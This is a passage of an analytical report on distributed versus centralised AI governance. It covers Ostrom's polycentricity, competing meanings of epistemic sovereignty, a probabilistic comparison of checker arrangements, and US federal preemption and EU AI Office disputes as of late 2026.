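# Participatory and distributed governance of AI, and whether epistemic sovereignty is compatible with common safety standards

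## What distributed governance and epistemic sovereignty mean

In distributed governance of artificial intelligence (AI), national governments, public testing institutes, private auditors and the people affected by AI share authority over it, instead of a single regulator holding it all. The choice between these arrangements matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because a handful of companies build them and people in most countries use them. The same model may answer questions in Lagos and Lyon, which have different laws, languages and ideas of what a harmful answer is.

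Epistemic sovereignty is a community's authority to decide what counts as knowledge, evidence and harm in matters that affect it. It seems to conflict with common safety standards, because a standard is common only if everyone who applies it interprets it in roughly the same way, and somebody has to decide what that interpretation is. Whether communities can keep their own judgement and still share standards is a question for political theory and the philosophy of science as well as AI policy. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words in different senses.

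### Who holds power, and who has a say

Under centralised enforcement, one body sets the rules, checks compliance and punishes breaches for everyone. Under polycentric governance, several independent bodies make and apply rules in overlapping areas, and none is in overall command. Under participatory governance, people affected by AI help decide its rules in ways that go beyond voting for representatives, such as sitting in an assembly chosen by lot (sortition). Both centralised and polycentric systems can be participatory, because participation concerns who has a say within the governing bodies, not how many bodies there are.

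AI governance is already polycentric. The legal scholar Urs Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, applies the word to a field in which no entity has final authority over the whole. The field includes the European Union's AI Act, Chinese rules on generative AI, a Council of Europe treaty, principles from the OECD and technical standards from the US agency NIST. Gasser's survey is partly out of date (President Trump revoked the US executive order on its list in January 2025), but there is still no entity with that authority.

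Power can be spread across many agencies without giving the public much say in their decisions. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) noticed that in metropolitan areas such as Los Angeles, the administrators of separate local agencies avoided open conflict by negotiating common problems among themselves. The talks were often secret, information about the agencies' differences tended not to get out, and residents had little part in the agreements.

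The reverse case is a company that consults its users. In *Position*, a paper proposing a "right to AI", Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) describe a private firm that takes in some user feedback but largely keeps control of the choice of training data and the model's behaviour. They adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which has eight rungs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. They put AI users at best on the middle rungs, such as informing and consultation, which Arnstein classed as tokenism. Much corporate consultation would fail the definition of participatory governance given above, because users are asked for their views but don't make the decisions. If the company bound itself to whatever its users voted for, that would clearly be participation, but the company would still be the only body that trains the model, runs the vote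 and checks whether the result has been carried out.

### From city government to shared resources

Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, trace the concept to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Its use in the study of government comes from a debate about how to run American metropolitan areas. Reformers in the 1950s thought a typical area, with its cities, counties and special districts, was split among too many governments and governed too little. They wanted to merge these governments into one large unit, which Ostrom and colleagues called "Gargantua". Ostrom and colleagues objected partly on grounds of method. They wrote that formally independent centres may get in each other's way, or may function as a system by competing, signing contracts and settling disputes. Which of these happens is an empirical question, they argued, and nobody should call the arrangement dysfunctional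 before studying it.

They also added an account of scale. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they defined the "public" of a decision as everyone it affects. The "political community" is the set of people whom the deciders take into account. Ideally both would match the formal boundary of the government in charge, but they rarely do. A spillover is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people outside the place where it was made. For example, a city that discharges its sewage downstream affects people who have no say in the decision. Pasadena suffered badly from smog but could not control it, because the air over southern California crossed city limits. Responsibility for controlling smog moved up to county districts and then increasingly to the state.

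Not every task has to move to a higher level along with the problem, though. In 1954 the new city of Lakewood began to buy its services from Los Angeles County instead of setting up its own departments, and other new cities copied it. The county set a price for one patrol car on continuous duty, including support services. Each city decided how much policing it wanted, and the county produced it. A small country could likewise decide what an AI model has to be tested for and pay a laboratory elsewhere to do the testing. But Ostrom and colleagues noted that the vendor's staff answer to the vendor, and that the buyer may end up knowing less about its own affairs.

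Lakewood and Pasadena were also under a state government, whose courts decided disputes between southern California water suppliers that drew on the same underground basins. Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity*, which restated the idea ten years later, describes independent elements that adjust to one another within a general system of rules, and Aligica and Tarko also include an overarching set of rules in their definition. A polycentric system can therefore have a common requirement, meaning a safety rule that holds in every participating place and that each place may add to but not subtract from. If anything, the theory presupposes such rules. But it does not supply a court to decide disputes, and no court has the authority over the countries where people use frontier models that California's courts had over its water agencies.

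Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Vincent's wife, spent the following decades testing the idea. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in several American cities and found no case in which a large centralised department did better, across a range of measures, than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. They also found that, unlike patrol, radio communication and crime laboratories worked more efficiently where only a few producers supplied them. The finding about laboratories may also apply to those that test AI models.

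She then turned to common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and groundwater, where each person's use leaves less for the rest and keeping people out is difficult. Economists had tended to assume that only private ownership or the state could save such resources from overuse. Ostrom collected cases of users who had managed them for generations and first looked for the particular rules that made the difference. There were none. The rules varied too much from site to site. One level up she did find regularities, and published them in 1990 as design principles. In the wording she had adopted by 2010 they come to this:

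- Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- Those who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves, or answer to them.
- Penalties start very low and grow if someone keeps breaking a rule.
- Disputes go to quick, cheap, local forums.
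- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance comes in nested layers.

Participation was not part of the 1961 definition, but Ostrom's principles include it as a feature of the systems that lasted. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies that had assessed the principles and found that two-thirds supported them. This is decent evidence about fisheries and irrigation canals, but it only partly applies to AI. A model is not a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense, because one person's use of a chatbot does not leave less for the next and a company can add or cut off users at will. Outsiders also cannot inspect a model on a company's servers without permission, whereas a fisher can look at a neighbour's nets. The first principle requires a clear boundary around the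 people concerned, which is hard to draw for a product that anyone with an internet connection may use. For AI, the principles are better treated as hypotheses than as findings.

### Several claims under one name

The political idea of sovereignty over knowledge is older than AI. In *decolonial* writing, it is the claim of a people or community whose knowledge colonial rule dismissed to have the authority to decide what counts as knowledge. Ndlovu-Gatsheni (2026), in *Beyond Celebration*, takes as an example the United Nations' decision to devote the 2026 day of Indigenous peoples to midwives. He argues that honouring a midwife means taking a position on what counts as knowledge and who may produce it, and that selecting AI training data also means taking such a position. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, makes a related argument about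 the continent's AI policies.

A second use of the term concerns the freedom of a person or group to form views without being steered by others. Mushkani and colleagues write of "epistemic autonomy", the ability to develop independent perspectives on what is true or valuable, and worry that a few centrally controlled systems could narrow the range of opinion. *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (Hantula, Vahti and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, lists four rights, the last of which is to form opinions about AI free from coercion or manipulation. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) uses the term "cognitive sovereignty" and focuses on assistants that remember their users for years. This freedom can conflict with the decolonial claim, because a community with full authority over its own knowledge may still give its members very little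 freedom to dissent.

Governments mostly use the term in a third sense, to mean control over chips, data centres, data and models. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for increasing a country's ability to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. It concludes that almost no country can control the whole chain, from minerals and energy to applications, and recommends alliances and a mix of suppliers instead. The report discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors to both institutes behind it, and says that donations did not influence its findings. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) also describes full control as costly, and adds that the term has no stable meaning. Chile and Taiwan pursue sovereignty by building open models for cultural autonomy, while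 France and Brazil do so by building up regulatory oversight. In earlier debates about internet sovereignty, the same vagueness helped authoritarian governments make censorship sound respectable. *The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026) examines how such governments now use the idea to influence the global rules for AI.

From here on, "epistemic sovereignty" means a community's authority over its knowledge, and "AI sovereignty" means a state's control of infrastructure and models. The two should not be conflated, because either can exist without the other. A state could own every chip on its territory and still ignore what its minorities know about their own land or medicine, and Effoduh charges that talk of "digital sovereignty" can hide this neglect. A people with no data centre can have firm rules about who may use its knowledge and on what terms. The Stanford HAI researchers mention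 a Māori approach to data based on guardianship and community consent, which differs as much from state control as from the market.

Joseph Rouse's 1996 essay "Beyond Epistemic Sovereignty" uses the term in nearly the opposite sense. According to Slowik's *Rouse-ing out the Legitimation Project*, Rouse meant a detached position from which someone could assess all conflicting claims and methods, and he thought no such position exists. For Rouse, disputes about what is legitimate knowledge are on the same level as any other dispute about what is true. Decolonial writers use the term for a community's authority over its own knowledge, which they want communities to have, but they share Rouse's view that no one can judge all parties from above. Rouse's argument also counts against a community that treats its own verdicts as beyond challenge, because that community claims the sovereignty he rejected,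 on a smaller scale.

Slowik asks whether scripture is as good as data if nobody stands above the dispute between a biologist and a creationist. Rouse answered that in any real conflict there is a burden of proof, and that people and things have to line up to support it. Slowik asks whose burden of proof this is. In a world of creationists, scripture might meet it, and if Rouse replies that biology is simply true, he has brought back the detached standard. I do not think Rouse fully answers this objection, but the exchange is useful for a narrower purpose. Countries that want a common safety requirement need to agree on who has to prove what in a particular kind of case, but they do not need to agree on a theory of knowledge.

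### Four powers

To show where such agreement is needed, this report divides epistemic sovereignty into four powers: to define harm, to produce evidence, to judge evidence and to decide what follows. This division is a working device, not established terminology.

A country's health ministry might have to decide whether a chatbot's medical answer is unsafe. For example, a pregnant woman in a rural district writes that she has a fever, and the chatbot tells her to see a doctor the same day and not to rely on a midwife. The nearest doctor is a day's journey away, but a midwife lives in her village.

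| Power | What the ministry has to settle | What it gives up by sharing the power |
|---|---|---|
| To define harm | Whether steering a patient away from the only nearby care counts as unsafe | The freedom to leave a shared harm off its own list |
| To produce evidence | Who questions the chatbot, in which languages, and who finds out what happened to patients | Sole control over the design of the tests |
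| To judge evidence | Whose grading counts, and how many bad answers are too many | The right to set aside a result that others accept |
| To decide what follows | A warning, a correction, a fine, a ban or nothing | The freedom to let a failing model stay in use |

A physician in the capital may well grade the answer as correct, since fever in pregnancy can be serious, while a midwife may grade it as dangerous. Because they disagree about the same answer, a larger sample of the chatbot's answers will not settle the matter by itself. They disagree partly about whether to judge harm against ideal care or against the care the patient can reach. They also disagree about facts, and evidence about what happens to women who set out on the journey would help with that.

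In practice, different bodies can also hold these powers. The ministry might keep the power to define harm but buy testing, as Lakewood bought policing, from a verifier, a body other than the developer that checks whether a model or company meets a requirement. If the ministry also signs an agreement of mutual recognition, under which it accepts another country's test or certificate as if it were its own, it shares part of its power to judge evidence, perhaps without noticing. Something similar happens if the verifier grades the answers with an automated judge, an AI model that marks another model's work, because the judge's standard for a good answer comes from its training and not from the ministry or the midwife.

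Keeping all four powers would not insulate the country either. If the developer changes the model to satisfy this ministry, patients elsewhere may get the changed answer too, and if another government approves the old version, people can carry its advice across the border. A common safety requirement is a response to such spillovers, and it might be as modest as a rule that a chatbot must not discourage a patient from seeking urgent care that she can reach. The ministry could also require the answer to mention midwives, but it could not drop the rule.

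We can say that a common requirement works if different bodies applying it to the same model reach the same verdict, and if a model that fails in one place cannot continue unchanged in the others. To find out which of the four powers must be shared, we can let each place keep a given power and see whether the verdicts still agree. If ministries with quite different lists of harms still fail the same models, they need to share only as much of the definition of harm as the requirement contains. If two laboratories run identical tests but reach opposite verdicts because their graders differ, places must share at least some of the power to judge evidence.

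## Choosing between one central enforcer and many overseers

People who want a central authority for AI often propose one like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a similar body to regulate the most capable AI models, as have Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) list these calls in *Network architecture for global AI policy* but reject them. They think consolidation is premature and that the existing mix of treaties, institutes, standards bodies and national laws better suits a fast-moving technology.

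Even the IAEA is only partly a central enforcer. Its inspectors check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license the reactors. The agency has little power to punish violations itself, so its board refers serious ones to the UN Security Council. The practical question for AI is therefore which tasks to give to one body, since the usual arguments for and against centralisation apply much better to some tasks than to others.

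### Knowledge that does not reach the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). A planner needs to know the particular circumstances of time and place, but that knowledge is scattered among many people, such as the shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. The planner instead receives statistics, which lump together cases that differ in ways that matter locally. In the earlier example of the pregnant woman with a fever, a central regulator might receive a table that counts the chatbot's answer as correct because it sent her to a doctor, without recording how far away the doctor was.

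In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott shows what can happen when a central authority acts on such a table anyway. Starting in the late eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with even rows of Norway spruce that were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew well, but later ones did worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil fertile, none of which appeared in their accounts. Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the practical local knowledge that such schemes ignore. A medical benchmark could do similar damage as a legal standard if developers trained chatbots to pass it and neglected whatever it didn't measure.

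But Hayek's remedy for dispersed knowledge was the price system, not a larger number of planners. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without having to know why. No price conveys the midwife's knowledge to the developer. Ten regulators in ten capitals may know as little about her district as one regulator in Geneva would. Hayek's argument therefore supports collecting evidence from the district itself, which a central body could also do.

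Some patterns also become visible only when somebody pools reports from many places. Scott himself gives the example of the US Centers for Disease Control, whose network of reporting hospitals helped it identify toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. Similarly, a chatbot failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand conversations would look like a fluke in any single district. And the developer and a few specialist testers have most of the knowledge about what a frontier model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Hayek and Scott therefore give a good reason to let local overseers judge local harm, but little reason to have fifty separate tests for dangerous capabilities.

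### Capture, abuse and single points of failure

A second worry about a central enforcer is that the wrong people may come to control it. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because a few firms with a lot at stake organise more easily than a public whose members each have little at stake. A single AI regulator would be an attractive target for this kind of influence, known as regulatory capture, because the companies it supervised would also supply most of its technical information and many of its officials' next jobs. Governments can also abuse the regulator's authority, since an official who can block a model can threaten to do so unless the company changes the model's answers about the government.

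Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, extend this concern to AI systems. They argue that some now function as centres of power alongside people, states and enterprises, though they do not treat the systems as persons. They propose dividing authority among all four on the model of separated powers and federalism. They limit the argument to liberal democracies with market economies, which leaves out China and its developers.

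Dividing authority does not reliably prevent capture, however. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that one interest can dominate a small society more easily than a large one, because a large society has more competing interests. A small country that depends on one company's data centres for jobs and tax revenue may be easier to capture than the European Union. If a developer can choose where to seek approval, it needs only one friendly regulator.

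A law that gives power to a central authority can also limit that power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. Renewal would require a fresh finding, and Congress would receive every order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

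These protections are sensible checks on overuse of the power, but they don't help if the Secretary fails to act. Under the bill, federal officials can restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through such orders. A private verifier that found an imminent danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but if the Secretary did nothing, no other part of the federal government could use the power.

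Aviation had a failure of this kind with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and regulators elsewhere relied heavily on its certificate. Two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, the day after the second crash. The European regulator followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. Having several regulators helped at that point, since some could act while the FAA hesitated. It had given much less protection before the crashes, because so many regulators had relied on the same examination.

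### Learning from different rules

If every place has the same rule, nobody can compare that rule with an alternative. Justice Louis Brandeis made this point about American federalism in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Kerry and colleagues similarly argue that international bodies will duplicate some of each other's efforts, but that this duplication creates natural experiments, in which some efforts succeed and others fail.

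American states have varied their AI laws. In June, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for biased systems. Legislators then came back with narrower bills on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and preventing catastrophes. This shows that states adapt, but it is weaker evidence that they learn what works, because legislators were responding to governors who thought the bills too burdensome for the industry, not to measured results.

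In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that mainly requires notices, before the original law's main duties had taken effect. The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. Perhaps it did, but nobody will find out whether those requirements would have reduced harm in Colorado. A policy experiment needs a rule that stays in force long enough, an outcome that somebody measures, and another place that measures the same outcome.

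Rare disasters are a harder problem, because there may be nothing to measure. Suppose one country's rules leave a 2% chance of disaster each year and another's leave 0.5%. Over ten years, the first country has an 82% chance of no disaster and the second a 95% chance. Ten years without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence of which rules are better. Regulators could learn faster from near misses if companies reported them in the same form everywhere, but that would require a common rule on reporting. Brandeis also assumed that an experiment in one state would not harm the others, which may not be true of a model that people can copy and use anywhere.

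### What spillovers do to separate decisions

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed both sides in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), using the history of other international regimes. They argued that a central body could have more political power and be more efficient, partly by sparing small states the burden of taking part in many separate forums. But it could also be slow and brittle, and it would be difficult to get many countries to join if its rules were strict. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

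Forum shopping, in which a state or company chooses whichever body will treat it best, can be a problem but sometimes has benefits. In the 1980s the United States and its allies moved negotiations over intellectual property from a UN agency to trade talks, where they had more leverage over poorer countries. In the 1990s campaigners against landmines left a UN forum that worked by consensus and obtained a treaty banning the weapons through separate negotiations. Whether such a move helps depends on whether those making it want a stronger or a weaker rule.

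Spillovers are the best reason for a common rule. Suppose ten jurisdictions each decide whether developers may release a model, and a bad release in any one of them harms people in all ten. Each has an independent 2% chance per year of permitting such a release. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.817, so the chance that at least one does is about 18.3% a year, and about 87% over ten years at the same rates. These figures are invented, but they show how the combined risk can be high even when each regulator is fairly careful.

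If one of the ten jurisdictions is lax, with a 20% risk per year, while the other nine stay at 2%, the joint risk rises to 33.3%. The nine would then do better to help the lax jurisdiction reduce its risk than to perfect their own rules. Eliminating their own risk would still leave everyone facing 20%, whereas bringing the lax one down to 2% would reduce the joint risk to 18.3%, even if the nine changed nothing themselves.

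A common requirement that brought all ten down to 0.5% would cut the joint risk sharply, to 4.9%. That is still more than twice the risk from a single world regulator with a 2% error rate, because any of the ten bodies could still give approval. To match that regulator, each of the ten would have to get its own risk down to about 0.2%. Shared rules therefore make up for separate decisions only if they are good enough to offset the number of places where a mistake can happen.

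Governments may also weaken their rules to attract business. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that companies already warn that compliance costs will drive AI development to less restrictive countries. But the political scientist David Vogel described the opposite effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California's strict limits on car exhaust became the standard for a much larger market because manufacturers wanted to sell cars in California. The effect of competition depends on whether a rule applies where a company builds its product or where it sells it. A developer can escape a rule on laboratories in California by moving to Nevada, but it can only escape a rule on models that Californians use by giving up its Californian customers, which would hurt it much more.

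Having many overseers can also duplicate costs. Ten countries that each pay for the same dangerous-capability test learn little more than one country would, unless the tests differ usefully. A few testers may be enough, as with the crime laboratories Elinor Ostrom studied. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a country that sends its only two specialists to five international forums may have nobody left to do the testing.

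### When extra checkers help

Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and keeps working when one part fails because data can take another route. They caution that the internet also helped harmful information spread and that engineers had to add security later. A more basic problem with the comparison is that a network needs only one open route to deliver a message, while a safety system has to close every route by which a dangerous model could get out. The redundancy that makes a network reliable could therefore give dangerous models more ways through a system of approvals.

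Three checkers can be much safer or much more dangerous than one, depending on how many of them must approve a release. Suppose each independently misses 20% of dangerous models, so that one checker alone would let 20% through. If all three must approve, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the developer can go from one checker to the next until somebody approves, a dangerous model is stopped only when all three catch it, which happens 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The other 48.8% get through.

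Requiring every checker to approve also blocks more safe models. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of them, again independently, the overall rejection rates for safe models are as follows:

| Arrangement | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Any two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 0.7% |
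| The developer needs only one of the three | 48.8% | About 0.01% |

The majority rule is better than a single checker on both counts, and it may be a reasonable choice where a mistake would be serious but not disastrous. For models that could kill large numbers of people, a society might accept that one safe model in seven waits for further review. The developer of a blocked model could fix the problem or supply better evidence, so the block would often mean only a delay.

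All of this assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent. They may not be, for example if the checkers use the same public test questions or the same automated judge. Suppose that 10% of dangerous models fall into a blind spot common to all three checkers, and that each checker still misses 20% overall. Each must then miss about 11% of the models outside the blind spot, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 is about 0.2. Even if all three have to approve a model, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%, of dangerous models pass. This is more than twelve times the figure for independent checkers. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would barely help, because at least 10% of dangerous models would still pass.

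Independence has the opposite effect in the example of the ten jurisdictions. One mistaken permission is enough to cause harm, so harm is less likely when the regulators' mistakes coincide than when they are spread over different years and places. If all ten regulators made exactly the same errors, the joint risk would be 2% instead of 18.3%. Variety among overseers is therefore valuable when any one of them can stop a release, but harmful when any one of them can let it through. The effect of a single approval or refusal matters more than the number of overseers, which much of the argument about central and distributed governance treats as the main issue.

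### A rule for dividing authority

Whether a country should make a decision alone depends partly on how much of the harm falls abroad. Suppose allowing some use of a model would bring a country a benefit of 10, with an expected harm of 4 at home and 9 abroad. If the country considers only its own interests, it will allow the use, since 10 is more than 4. But the total harm is 13, so everyone together would be better off if it did not. If the harm abroad were only 1, the country's decision would also be best for everyone together.

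A uniform rule fits some places badly. The economist Wallace Oates showed in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) that local governments that tailor public services to local wants do at least as well as a central government that gives everyone the same services, provided the services don't affect other areas and central provision is no cheaper. So the case for a common rule gets stronger as more harm crosses borders, and weaker as the right answer varies more from place to place.

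How easily a release can be reversed affects when it has to be checked and how many overseers should be able to block it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw a bad version within hours, so the harm is limited to what happened in the meantime. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, it cannot recall them because anyone can copy them. The check then has to come before release, and more than one independent body should be able to refuse approval.

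Together these considerations give a rule: **set a common requirement, and check it before release, for the part of a decision whose harm crosses borders and is hard to undo. Where harm crosses borders but people can undo it, let each place decide, and share reports and corrections. Leave everything else to the place that bears the consequences.**

| The harm | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
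| Crosses borders and is hard to undo | A common requirement applies everywhere, and any of several independent checkers can stop the release | A downloadable model that helps people make a biological weapon |
| Crosses borders but people can undo it | Each place decides, shares incident reports and can demand a correction | An update to a hosted chatbot that gives wrong drug doses |
| Stays local, and the right answer varies | The place itself | Whether a chatbot should recommend a midwife |
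| Stays local, and the right answer varies little | The place itself, which may buy tests or accept another's certificate | Arithmetic in a payroll assistant |

Some local harms are also hard to undo, and in those cases the affected place should do its own checks before the system is used. Many decisions need to be split, with common requirements covering only the effects that spill over to other places. In the earlier example, a common requirement covered urgent care, and the ministry decided whether the chatbot should mention midwives.

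The rule does not settle who classifies a harm, and this is where it is most open to abuse. A government might call its foreign critics' opinions a spillover in order to silence them, or call a lax developer's model a domestic matter in order to host the developer. It would help to require a government that wants to bind other places to show how the harm reaches its people, and one that wants an exemption to show that it can contain the harm. Containment would be very hard to show for a model with downloadable weights.

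### The American dispute over state laws

The United States has debated for more than a year whether federal law should override, or *preempt*, state AI laws. In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). That month, Republicans in Congress were also promoting wording to achieve this (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

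The president then acted without Congress, in steps that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed each step, says neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law.

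Apart from the legal question, these steps fit the rule above poorly. Spillovers justify a common requirement because it prevents harm that separate places would otherwise allow, but a lawsuit that removes a state's law doesn't replace it with a common requirement. The order would have the benefit of reducing companies' costs of complying with different laws, but it would do so by leaving some risks without an overseer at either level.

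Congress has come closer to a defensible division. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have frozen state laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported that states could still regulate how AI is used within their borders, but not how companies build it. This is roughly the line between local harm and spillover, since a developer usually builds one model for the whole country, while a school or an employer uses it in a particular place. The draft also contained federal duties on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Critics objected to the limit on what states could add. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan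 AI regulation bill*).

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. These harms mostly cross state lines and are hard to undo. The July version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about those risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. California has legislated on part of this area with SB 813, under which the state designates private verifiers. States would keep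 their general laws and their rules on AI use, the protection of minors and their own purchasing.

The bill would also divide enforcement. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the detailed rules, but state attorneys general who opted in could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so they could pursue a developer even if the federal government chose not to. This is a good use of several overseers because they apply one requirement and none can waive it for the others.

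Under the rule proposed here, the remaining flaw in the July version was its ceiling on state laws. The best defence of the ceiling is that strict state laws have spillovers too. If California requires a company to change how it trains its model, the company may change the model for everyone, and people in Texas have to live with the change without having voted for it. This defence is weak for audits, publications and incident reports, which a company can provide to one state without changing the product in another. For these, the problem is mainly duplicated paperwork, which states could reduce by accepting the federal audit and asking only for what it leaves out.

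Trahan seems to have moved in this direction. Broadband Breakfast says that her revised summary of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave stronger protections in place. This is a common requirement in the sense used here. It leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective", which may be hard to judge. For example, the July version lets developers redact parts of their transparency reports to protect public safety. A state that banned such redactions would give its residents more information about a model's dangers, but might also give more to attackers. The court or federal official who decides whether such a law is more protective will hold part of the power to judge evidence.

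As of early December 2026, none of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In the Senate, three negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Democrats take control of the House in January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a possible veto by a president who wants light regulation. For now the states keep their laws, though they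 still face the federal lawsuits and the threat to their broadband money.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union has moved on one point from national supervision towards a central office. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with them. This split is awkward when one company makes both the model and the system. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the cause may be the model, the instructions that the company adds to it, or both, and national authorities could open separate investigations into the same fault.

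In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer. The office would also supervise AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Critics attacked the package mainly for loosening the Act's duties. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues quote Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who said it "will let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU". Who should supervise is a separate question, because central and national offices can both enforce either weak or strict rules.

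The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Parliament and the member states had already changed it, so the final division of supervision may differ from the one the Commission proposed. The following argument is a test of the Commission's proposal.

Experience with European privacy law supports central enforcement by the Commission. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads most cross-border cases. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish authority became their lead regulator, and other authorities complained that it was slow and lenient. In 2023 the EU board of national authorities had to instruct it to fine Meta, which led to a €1.2 billion penalty. A developer's choice of headquarters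 should not decide who checks a model that people use in all 27 member states. The AI Office avoids this problem, and it can order one correction to a model without waiting for 27 authorities to agree.

But the Commission's dividing line depends on who built the system, which does not always match the source of the harm. Imagine two chatbots that run on the same model and give the same bad advice to patients in Finland. One belongs to the model's developer and would come under the AI Office. The other belongs to a Finnish start-up that licenses the model, and would stay with the Finnish authority. In both cases the advice is bad for local reasons, perhaps because of how Finnish clinics work, so Finnish officials are better placed to notice it. If the fault were instead in the model itself, the AI Office would be better placed to have it corrected, whichever company owned the chatbot.

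A division by spillover would therefore give the AI Office the power to investigate and correct the model, and leave national authorities the power to gather evidence on how people use both chatbots and to restrict harmful uses in their own countries. It would also let a national authority require the AI Office to open a case and answer within a fixed time. Otherwise, a central office with too few staff, or too few speakers of Finnish, could become a bottleneck, as Ireland was.

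## Running public deliberation on AI and using its results

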